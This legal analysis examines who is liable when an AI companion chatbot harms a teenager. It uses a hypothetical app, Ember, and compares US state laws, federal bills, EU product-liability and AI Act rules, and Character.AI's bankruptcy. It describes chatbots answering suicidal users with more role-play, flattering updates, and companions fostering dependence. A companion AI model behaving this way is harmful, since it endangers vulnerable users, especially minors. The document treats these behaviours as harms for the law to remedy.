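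The remedies vary by state. A Californian who wins can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, but the money goes to a suicide prevention fund and the family receives nothing under the statute. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) lists Washington's remedies as actual damages, possibly tripled, plus injunctions and legal fees. These come from the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets private plaintiffs sue only over injury to their business or property. A subscription fee might qualify, but the teenager's psychological injury probably wouldn't, so the family would still need tort law.

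### Could the provider count as an operator too?

Of the statutory definitions, California's is the least likely to cover the provider of a hosted model, because the provider sells the model to the deployer, and the deployer makes the platform available to users.

New York's wording is looser, but the better reading is probably that the deployer alone operates the companion. The legislature defined an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship and separately defined an AI model as a component of an information system, so a provider that runs the model operates the component. The provider could also be said to "operate" the companion for its users, since its computers produce every reply.

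*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* also mentions an operator's affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. The wording leaves unclear whether an owner must itself operate the companion to be covered. If not, the duty might reach a model provider that takes a large stake in a companion startup, as some do with promising customers.

In Washington's statute, the phrase "controls access" seems to fit a company that decides which users get in. A family could argue that it also covers a hosted provider, which can shut the app down by closing the deployer's account, but the bill's history supports the narrower reading. As first filed, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2025) counted anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot as an operator. A separate section exempted underlying general-purpose models, unless somebody offered, configured or deployed them as companions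 or they behaved like companions. Ember's model arguably behaves like one, so that version might well have covered its provider.

Neither provision is in the final act. The provider would say that legislators deliberately removed developers, and the family would reply that they also removed the exemption. The provider's argument is stronger, because the exemption had little purpose once developers were removed. The final definition of a "user" still excludes any "operator, developer, or agent thereof", which suggests that legislators distinguished developers from operators.

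#### Laws that differ in kind

According to Orrick's *Idaho*, the state defines an operator as someone who "develops and makes available" a conversational AI service, so a company must do both. Ember's deployer fits because it built the service, though not the model. A company that only resells someone else's finished chatbot might not fit.

Connecticut is stricter about minors. Tobey and colleagues explain that the state forbids a company to offer minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. California's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025. A deployer can't judge what its chatbot is capable of without knowing a good deal about the model. Connecticut's rule therefore gives it a strong reason to demand the provider's test results, though the provider has no matching duty to hand them over.

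California added a second law in September 2026, named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the bill as it stood in late June, before further amendments. That version still defined the operator as whoever makes the chatbot available. It required the operator to assess risks in the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", including the risk of severe emotional harm that was reasonably foreseeable in a reasonable child, even without physical injury. Minors who suffered actual harm could sue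 for actual and punitive damages.

### Can either company blame the AI?

California's AB 316, which the governor had signed by October 2025 (Governor of California, 2025), covers both the model provider and the app deployer but creates no new duty for either. Under the law, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

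Because Ember's provider developed the model and its deployer used it, AB 316 would bar both from arguing that the model acted autonomously when it ignored the child. Each company could still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Losing the autonomy defence would therefore matter little to the provider, which could still make its main argument, that the deployer's persona disabled the safeguard. It is less clear whether the provider could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular reply. That is close to saying the AI acted autonomously, but a court might accept it as an argument about foreseeability.

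### What would Congress do?

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would place the duty mainly on developers. It would create a federal product-liability claim against them for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused harm by substantially modifying the AI system or intentionally misusing it.

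Retraining Ember's model would be a strong example of substantial modification, but giving it a persona is a weaker one because the model stays unchanged. Adding a persona is also hardly misuse, unless the provider has prohibited companion apps.

The deployer might still have a duty, though, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system for certain purposes, and a deployer can also be a developer. If the relevant system is Ember and not the model inside it, the deployer designed that system and is a developer even if it didn't modify the model. This reading makes more sense for companion apps, because it would be strange to treat the company that invented the character as only a user of someone else's product.

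The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. As introduced, it would also punish anyone who designs, develops or makes available a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or self-harm. The words "design" and "develop" could cover the model provider, but the provider would object that it had developed a model and not Ember's chatbot. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a bill from June, goes back to placing duties on the operator.

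None of these bills appears to have become law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026) notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The advocacy group wants Congress to put such duties on developers as well as deployers.

Congress doesn't appear to have overridden the state laws either. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with onerous ones. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* cautions that such an order doesn't carry the same weight as an act of Congress. The order also told officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws when they drafted federal legislation. That exception would protect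 many of the rules for minors but perhaps not those for adults. States have kept legislating, and a deployer would be unwise to ignore their laws in the hope that a court strikes them down.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their companion products and how they make money from engagement.

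Several of the companies that received the FTC's orders supply models to other businesses, but the FTC asked about the chatbots they offer to the public themselves. Snap's answers are the most relevant to the supply chain because its chatbot runs on outside models, and they could show what a large deployer learns from its suppliers. The inquiry is a study, and receiving an order does not mean a company is accused of wrongdoing.

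A later FTC decision suggests that the agency is unlikely to act against suppliers for now. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025. Fake reviews are very different from a child in crisis, but the FTC would need a similar theory to pursue Ember's provider for what the deployer did with the model.

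### How the statutes apply to Ember

The table assumes that the deployer offers Ember in all three states. AB 316 would apply to both companies in every version if the family sued in California.

| Version of Ember | Who has duties under the three state laws? | Who could be liable if the AI LEAD Act passed? |
|---|---|---|
| A: persona on a hosted model | The deployer; probably not the provider | The provider; also the deployer if Ember itself counts as the product |
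| B: fine-tuned through the provider's service | The deployer; probably not the provider | The provider; very likely the deployer too, because of the retraining |
| C: downloaded and retrained | The deployer only | The deployer; the provider only for a defect in the original model |
| D: integrated with the provider's engineers | The deployer; the provider too if it helps run the app or decides who may use it | Very likely both |

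In Version D, the provider's engineers help design the companion. This exposes the provider to a component-part claim in tort, but it doesn't make the provider an operator under any of the three states' statutes.

### When only the provider can repair the model

An operator can meet part of its crisis duty without the provider's help. Ember's deployer could run its own filter on incoming messages and show a crisis line outside the role-play whenever a user mentioned suicide. It is therefore reasonable to hold the deployer responsible for the referral.

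In the tests by Mock and colleagues, protective instructions had almost no effect on how often chatbots' replies missed indirect signs of suicide risk. A deployer that discovers this weakness in a hosted model can add filters, switch to another model or close the app, but it can't repair the model. The three state laws don't require the provider to repair it, share its safety tests or announce an update in advance.

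Washington's ban on excessive praise could require a deployer to address a problem its provider caused. If a provider released an update as flattering as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, and Ember started praising teenagers excessively, the deployer would have to take reasonable measures against it, perhaps within days. The provider would not have violated the act unless it was also an operator.

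In version C, the deployer runs the model and can retrain it, so the company with the duty also has the access needed to fix it. But a lone developer who can download a model and give it a personality may not know how to rebuild its crisis response.

Operator laws put some indirect pressure on providers, because deployers that face penalties should prefer safer models. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 that would strengthen this pressure. Tobey and colleagues report that, in judging whether a company had taken reasonable measures, the attorney general would consider which safeguards were available, how effective they were, and how well the company had tested and monitored its product. A deployer that picked a weak model when a safer one was available could find that choice hard to justify. But this works only if deployers know which models are safer and regulators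 catch the deployers that don't care, and neither seems likely for an app with 400 users.

### Why did legislators stop at the operator?

The California, New York and Washington statutes give no reason for leaving out companies that only supply a model. Washington's findings hint at one, since they describe the danger as prolonged, personalised and emotionally adaptive conversation. The app deployer sells those conversations, knows or can find out who is having them, and is the easiest company for a regulator to find. A provider's model might serve thousands of other businesses that have nothing to do with companionship. These are decent reasons to place the duty on the deployer first, but they don't justify giving the provider no duties at all.

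The industry's recorded objections mostly concern the burden on operators. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of a business coalition, called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Assembly committee said the coalition found the obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome, and reported that American Innovators Network objected to disproportionate costs for startups. The complaint about startups is reasonable, but it also supports giving model providers some of the work, since they can test a crisis response once for all their customers.

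OpenAI supported the bill, saying that it paired strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools. It had earlier worked with the advocacy group Common Sense Media on a ballot measure on chatbots, which the two organizations dropped. The bill places real obligations on OpenAI as the operator of ChatGPT, but a law that covers only operators burdens a model provider much less than one that made it answer for every app its customers build.

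The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for legislators to adapt, distinguishes developers from operators and treats a developer that deploys its own system as both. Its definitions also mention a chatbot's underlying models and components, so legislators who want to include providers can start from that wording.

Ember's provider might argue that when California's SB 243 assigned crisis protection to the operator, it relieved everyone else of that duty. That argument has little support, because the statute's duties and remedies add to those under other law. New Jersey's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Bexiga*, the punch-press case.

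## How does European law divide the duty?

European law places more responsibility on model providers than the American companion-chatbot statutes do. A new product liability directive lets an injured person claim compensation from both the company behind an app and the maker of a defective part inside it. The AI Act, the EU's main regulation on artificial intelligence, also gives both companies duties, but regulators enforce them and the Act doesn't compensate victims.

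The two laws use different words for the same companies. The directive calls both companies "manufacturers". The AI Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers "providers" of AI systems and of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. Ember's app deployer is a provider under the Act because it developed an AI system. The Act uses "deployer" for anyone who uses an AI system professionally, such as a clinic that offers Ember to its patients.

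### When does the new directive apply?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, which is a day earlier than the original, and the EU hasn't postponed it.

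Apps already on the market stay under the old law, which doesn't mention software. But under the directive's preamble, a product that is substantially changed by an update counts as newly marketed. Moving Ember to a different model might be a substantial change, but a small bug fix wouldn't be. Courts will have to decide which updates are substantial for a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and that five countries, including Spain, had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government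 had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a country adopts the directive, a family there can't rely on it directly against a private company, but a court would interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

### Ember with a persona

Suppose Ember and its model both enter the German market in 2027, and the deployer has given a hosted model a persona, as in version A.

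The family would first have to show that it is suing over a product. Article 4 defines products to include software, and under the preamble this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud. The app and the hosted model both qualify, so the family avoids an argument that American plaintiffs still have to win.

The companies could reply that the complaint is about words, and that the preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. It held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But a newspaper prints advice that somebody wrote, while a chatbot's software generates its replies as it runs. According to the preamble, software can cause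 damage "through its execution", and a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The family has the better argument, though no court has decided the point for a chatbot.

The next requirement is *damage*. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The 15-year-old's illness would qualify if a doctor certified it and it affected the teenager's general health. The family wouldn't need to show a physical injury or a special relationship, as they usually would under American negligence law. Loneliness or heavy use wouldn't qualify without a diagnosis. Under the preamble, courts should consider the World Health Organization's classification, which lists gaming disorder but has no separate diagnosis for dependence on a chatbot.

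Compensation covers financial losses such as the cost of therapy, but it covers pain and suffering only as far as national law does. German law has long allowed such awards, but a teenager without earnings could recover very little in a country that restricts them.

A product is *defective* under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The court considers reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. Foreseeable use includes predictable misbehaviour by children, according to the preamble, so the deployer would struggle to blame the teenager for ticking a false age box. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Ember looks defective because it responded to suicidal thoughts with more role-play.

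Whether the model is defective is harder to decide, because it depends on whether the public can expect a model to keep its crisis response when it is given an ordinary persona. Evidence that a rival's model does so with the same persona would help show a defect, but under Article 7 the existence of a better product isn't enough by itself to prove one.

#### Which company is liable?

Under Article 8, the deployer is liable as Ember's manufacturer, even if the defect came from the model it built into the app. The provider is also liable if a defect in the model made Ember defective. A hosted model counts as a component whether a court treats it as software or as a digital service that Ember can't work without.

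Article 11 gives the provider, as the component's maker, a defence if it proves that Ember's defect is attributable to Ember's design or to instructions the deployer gave the provider. The second ground suits a supplier that builds a part to a customer's specification. A model provider would certainly argue that the deployer's system instructions also count, since its computers receive them. But every app deployer writes system instructions, so a court that accepted this argument would relieve hosted-model providers of liability in almost every case.

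It makes more sense to ask whether Ember's design would have been safe with a sound model. If so, the defence should fail, but it should succeed if the deployer deliberately worked around the crisis response. The directive doesn't specify what happens when the defect is attributable to both companies, which is probably the most important open question for version A.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence looks weak for a hosted model because it doesn't cover defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, including its own updates. A provider that updated Ember's model to be more flattering would therefore remain liable for a defect the update introduced. American cases about machines, by contrast, mostly judge the product as it was on the day of sale.

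The other is the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The provider can't use it merely because nobody knows how to fix the defect. Mock and colleagues have measured how often chatbots miss indirect signs of suicide risk, so this defect is discoverable. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps this defence for most products and that Finland will continue to exclude it.

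#### How would the family prove it?

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile a new document, such as a readable summary of its crisis tests. If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

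These disclosure rules apply between the parties to the lawsuit, while national law governs access to documents held by anyone else. A family that sues only the deployer might never see the provider's tests, which is a good reason to sue both companies.

The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes. Ramakrishnan's proposal for American law has a similar rule. A character that encourages a suicide might qualify, but Ember's failure to notice a crisis is a less obvious malfunction. The court presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect. Under the preamble, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases, of which there are very few.

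The most useful presumption is for technically complex cases. If the family faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or causation, it only has to show that the missing element is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity and says the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. This is a large concession in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, though it may do little more than bring them close to the American standard of "more likely than not". A one-in-three chance that a chatbot caused an illness probably wouldn't count as likely under either system. The presumptions are also rebuttable, so evidence that the teenager was seriously ill before downloading Ember could defeat the claim.

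Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test than "excessive difficulties". The directive doesn't clearly permit that, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle it.

#### Liability between the companies

If both companies are liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the family can collect the whole award from either one. Article 15 stops the companies' contracts from limiting what the family can claim.

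The directive lets a small software supplier protect itself from a customer's claims by contract. If a small company's filter fails inside a larger company's app, the larger company can't recover its losses from the small one if it waived that right in their contract. This rule was written for small suppliers, but in Ember's case the buyer is small and the supplier is large, so the rule doesn't protect a lone developer like Seewa AI's when a model provider demands an indemnity.

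### Ember with a retrained model

In version C the deployer downloaded an open-weight model and retrained it, so the first dispute is whether the directive covers the provider. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably be exempt, and the deployer alone would then be liable for any defect in the model.

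A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify. Under the directive, free distribution is commercial if it happens in the course of business, but posting open-source software in a public repository doesn't normally count as marketing it. The licence may also matter, because the preamble describes open-source licences as letting anyone use and change the software freely, while Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibits certain uses. No court has decided whether a model with such restrictions is open source in this sense.

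If the directive does apply, the deployer's retraining comes next. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
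- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Retraining that removes the crisis response clearly increases the risk. Whether the change was unforeseen depends on the provider's own documents. If the provider wrote "customers may turn this into a romantic companion" in its risk assessment, the retraining could fall short of a substantial modification. Planning ahead would then put the provider at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage may be small. The provider can still argue that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the files, and the deployer is liable as Ember's manufacturer anyway.

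The licence could also expose the provider to liability for later changes to the model. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it, and a provider can't escape liability for a later defect by blaming a substantial modification within its control. Open-weight licences usually permit retraining expressly. According to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but the preamble doesn't discuss licences that permit changes. Courts will probably hesitate to make a provider liable for whatever strangers do with its files. The provider's consent is much harder to dispute in version B, where it retrains the model through its own service.

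So in version C the deployer is very likely liable. The provider is probably liable only if the original model handled crises badly, or if ordinary retraining destroyed its crisis response so easily that the model was defective on release.

| Question | New directive | American courts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a product? | Yes, if somebody supplies it commercially | Disputed |
| Is psychological illness enough without physical injury? | Yes, if medically recognised | Often not in negligence |
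| Version A: what happens if the provider blames the persona? | It must prove that Ember's design or the deployer's instructions caused the defect | The family must prove that the model was defective or that the provider helped design the app |
| Version C: does it matter that the retraining was foreseeable? | Yes, partly through the provider's risk assessment | Not for a design claim in New York, but it does in New Jersey |
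| Can the family see internal tests? | Yes, after showing a plausible claim, within limits | Usually, once the case survives a motion to dismiss |

A European family has a clearer route to holding a company liable than an American family does, but it may recover less money. European courts rarely award punitive damages, and they tend to award much less for suffering than American juries do.

### What does the AI Act require of each company?

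The AI Act's bans apply mostly to the app deployer. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that are likely to cause significant harm by distorting people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A model on its own isn't an AI system under the Act, so a company that supplies only the model is not the obvious target.

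Ember's missed crisis is probably not manipulation. The case for manipulation would be stronger if a character made a 15-year-old feel guilty for logging off, particularly if the messages kept the teenager from sleeping or seeking help. In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for the Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency without requiring physical harm. The Act's preamble already mentions harm to psychological health as a form of significant harm. But a regulator would still have to show that the system distorted the user's behaviour, and no court has yet ruled on a companion app under Article 5.

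Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required model providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The required minimum includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, how it works with other software, and the type and origin of its training data, but not the results of crisis tests. A deployer could argue that a crisis response that fails under a persona is a limitation the provider must disclose. That reading seems right but is untested. In version C, the deployer may not receive any of this documentation, because the Act exempts most free and open-source models from this duty.

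Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, requires suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the company behind an AI system, but only if the system is high-risk. That category covers uses such as recruitment and education, and usually doesn't include ordinary companion apps.

#### When does retraining make the deployer a model provider?

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure, it applies a third of the AI Act's thresholds instead.

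Ember's deployer is far below the threshold. Suppose the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Retraining it to the threshold would take about 5 trillion. Ten thousand sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 million, which is 500,000 times less. Yet even a small amount of retraining can damage how a model responds to a user in crisis. The threshold measures the amount of retraining, which is a sensible way to decide who should document a model but a poor guide to whether the retraining made it dangerous.

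The deployer in version C therefore remains the provider of an AI system, while the original company remains the provider of the model. But if the original company clearly excluded the EU market, then under the guidelines the company that brings the model into an EU product counts as the model's provider.

#### What does the Code of Practice add?

In July 2025 the Commission also received a voluntary Code of Practice that model providers can follow to show that they comply. Its safety chapter is for the most capable models and names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. But it defines this as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. That definition isn't meant for one teenager's dependence on Ember, although it might cover a model that fostered dependence in millions of users.

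The chapter's rules on serious incidents may be more useful. Signatories must track and report serious incidents involving their models, including deaths and serious harm to mental health. A provider that did this properly would learn about failures in its customers' apps, and its reports could later be evidence in court of what it knew.

#### Which dates have changed?

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly delayed rules that don't affect Ember. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for the leasing industry. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that the bans and the duties on general-purpose models remain in place. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that two further bans, covering AI that generates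 sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. These bans matter to some companion apps with image generators.

According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. ChatGPT fits that description but Ember doesn't, so a national authority would supervise the Ember app while the AI Office supervised the model. Neither authority would automatically see how the app and the model fail together.

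A breach of the AI Act could still help the family in court. Under the product liability directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Article 5 of the AI Act is plausibly such a rule. The duty to give documents to app deployers is a weaker example because it protects users only indirectly.

### What did the AI Liability Directive offer?

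The Commission proposed another law in 2022 to help people who sue over a company's carelessness with AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one, such as Ember's missing crisis response. For a system that isn't high-risk, courts could have presumed this only if they found the link excessively difficult to prove. The family would still have had to show that the missing response caused the illness. The proposal's rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk systems, so they would probably not have helped the family.

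Ember's family loses less from the withdrawal than it might seem, because the product liability directive has its own presumptions. People whose injuries fall outside that directive lose more, because they must prove causation under ordinary national rules. An example is a user with serious distress but no diagnosis, in a country whose negligence law would compensate that distress.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. That is a poor answer for an injured user, because fines under the AI Act go to public funds, not to the user.

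### A proposal written for companions

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate companion chatbots for minors directly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that companies offering AI companions or general chatbots to minors would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it. Companies would also have to assess risks before launch and, unless they were small businesses, monitor them afterwards.

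That exemption would cover many companion apps, including those whose deployers are least likely to notice a problem on their own. Roeingh also points out that the proposal doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, even though training can produce the constant agreeableness that encourages attachment. Ember's deployer would have to prevent dependence, but the provider would have no matching duty to supply a less flattering model. Parliament and the member states could still change this, since Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) puts the law's adoption in 2028 at the earliest.

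## Who pays when both companies are at fault and one is bankrupt?

The solvent company pays its own share, and in some states it must also cover part or all of what the bankrupt company owes. The difference between states' rules can amount to millions of dollars for an injured family.

When several parties are at fault, the jury usually gives each a percentage. The supplier's share can be small, like the 5% that a jury gave the maker of the meat grinder. How much each party then owes depends on the state. Under joint and several liability, which is also the EU directive's rule, each liable party can be made to pay the whole award, however small its share. Under a rule of separate shares, each party owes only its own percentage, so the injured person loses the share of any party that can't pay.

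California combines the two approaches. Under Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, liability remains joint for economic losses, such as therapy bills and lost earnings, but each party pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain, distress and the loss of a loved one's company. Most of an award for emotional harm usually covers non-economic losses, especially if the victim is a teenager who hasn't started a career.

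Suppose a jury awards Ember's family $10 million, of which $2 million is for economic losses. The jury assigns 70% of the fault to the deployer and 30% to the provider, but the deployer cannot pay anything.

| Rule | Where it would usually apply | Provider pays | Family never collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | Florida; New Jersey, if the provider is less than 60% at fault | $3 million | $7 million |
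| Joint liability for economic losses only | California under Proposition 51; New York, with exceptions, if the provider is no more than 50% at fault | $4.4 million | $5.6 million |
| Joint and several liability | The EU's new product liability directive; some California product claims | $10 million | Nothing |

The $4.4 million is all $2 million of the economic loss plus 30% of the $8 million noneconomic loss. If the victim were an adult with a career, with $8 million in economic loss and $2 million in noneconomic loss, the same provider would owe $8.6 million. Proposition 51 therefore reduces what families recover most when the injury is mainly emotional.

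In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a case about a defective bicycle, a California appeals court held that Proposition 51 doesn't apply to strict liability claims against companies in one product's chain of distribution. A company in the chain therefore can't reduce what it owes the injured person by blaming another company in the chain. If Ember's model is a product and was itself defective, the provider could owe the full $10 million, but if the family can prove only negligence, it owes $4.4 million.

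The provider could try to avoid *Wimberly* by arguing that something other than the model, such as Ember's log-in rewards, caused part of the injury. The family would reply that the rewards and the model are parts of one product. That reply is stronger in a case about a missed crisis than in one about dependence that grew over months.

A jury can generally assign fault to a company that isn't in court, but the defendant has to prove that the absent company was at fault. When the deployer is gone, only the family is left to defend the deployer's conduct. Even a family that blames the deployer may end up playing down its fault, because any fault assigned to the deployer reduces what the family can actually collect.

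Florida abolished joint liability for most negligence and product claims in 2006. If Garcia had won at trial on those claims, Google would probably have owed only its own share of the damages, even if Character Technologies had been bankrupt.

### Can the provider get its money back?

A company that pays more than its share can usually sue the others for the excess, a claim lawyers call *contribution*. If Ember's provider paid the full $10 million, it could claim $7 million from the deployer. An *indemnity* clause, like the one in OpenAI's services agreement, could entitle the provider to recover the entire $10 million from the deployer, even if the deployer couldn't pay it.

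Neither helps much against a bankrupt company. If the deployer's creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, the $7 million claim brings in $700,000. A provider that has not yet paid the family may recover nothing, because American bankruptcy courts must generally reject a claim for reimbursement while it remains contingent. The provider is then the only defendant worth suing, as DuPont was after Vitek went bankrupt.

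### What happened to Character.AI?

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its business. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

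The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. Its figures come from Adams's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. A companion app can evidently fail for ordinary commercial reasons and leave injured users with nobody to collect damages from.

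Adams also wrote that the company had cut costs by retraining open-weight models instead of developing its own. That supports Sacra's account of the switch and puts Character.AI's later conversations in much the same position as version C of Ember. A user injured after the switch would face a bankrupt deployer and a model provider that had probably given up control of its files.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models at an auction on 1 December. Its bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual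 property and for certain legal claims that Character.ai holds. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to close them around the end of the month.

Injured users may receive little of this money. In a Chapter 11 case, lenders generally have first claim on their collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. People with unpaid injury claims normally share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. The two winning bids bring in at most about $44.7 million in cash. In August the company was still losing $8–9 million a month, and at that rate it would lose over $20 million between the filing and the planned closing.

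A bankruptcy filing also halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but usually not those against its co-defendants, so a family could keep suing a model provider while its claim against the deployer is on hold. The families who settled in January 2026 are better off than later claimants, provided the companies paid them before October.

### Does the buyer take on old claims?

Smirks and Pangs, the buyer, has tried hard to avoid paying. According to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract it signed in November, before the auction raised the price, requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before closing. In the same contract, Character Technologies made promises about privacy, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but those promises expire when the sale closes.

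Such protection is common in bankruptcy sales. General Motors sold most of its business to a new company in 2009 under an order that gave the buyer similar protection. When Texas sued the new company in 2024 over its collection of driving data, a bankruptcy judge made the state remove allegations about the old company's conduct, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*. But the buyer had agreed in the sale contract to take on liabilities for deaths and injuries involving GM vehicles, as the judge noted in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2025). A court approving the sale of a companion app could encourage the buyer to accept similar liabilities, though bidders would presumably offer less money.

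A buyer's protection from the bankrupt company's liabilities can also fail. In 2016 a federal appeals court let drivers with faulty ignition switches sue the new General Motors over the old company's conduct, because the old company had known, or should have known, about the switches and had not given those drivers proper notice of the sale. Character Technologies posted its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* on its blog on 5 November, with objections due on 18 November. If that were the only notice a user received, a court might well find it inadequate, particularly for a teenager who didn't yet know that the app had made them ill.

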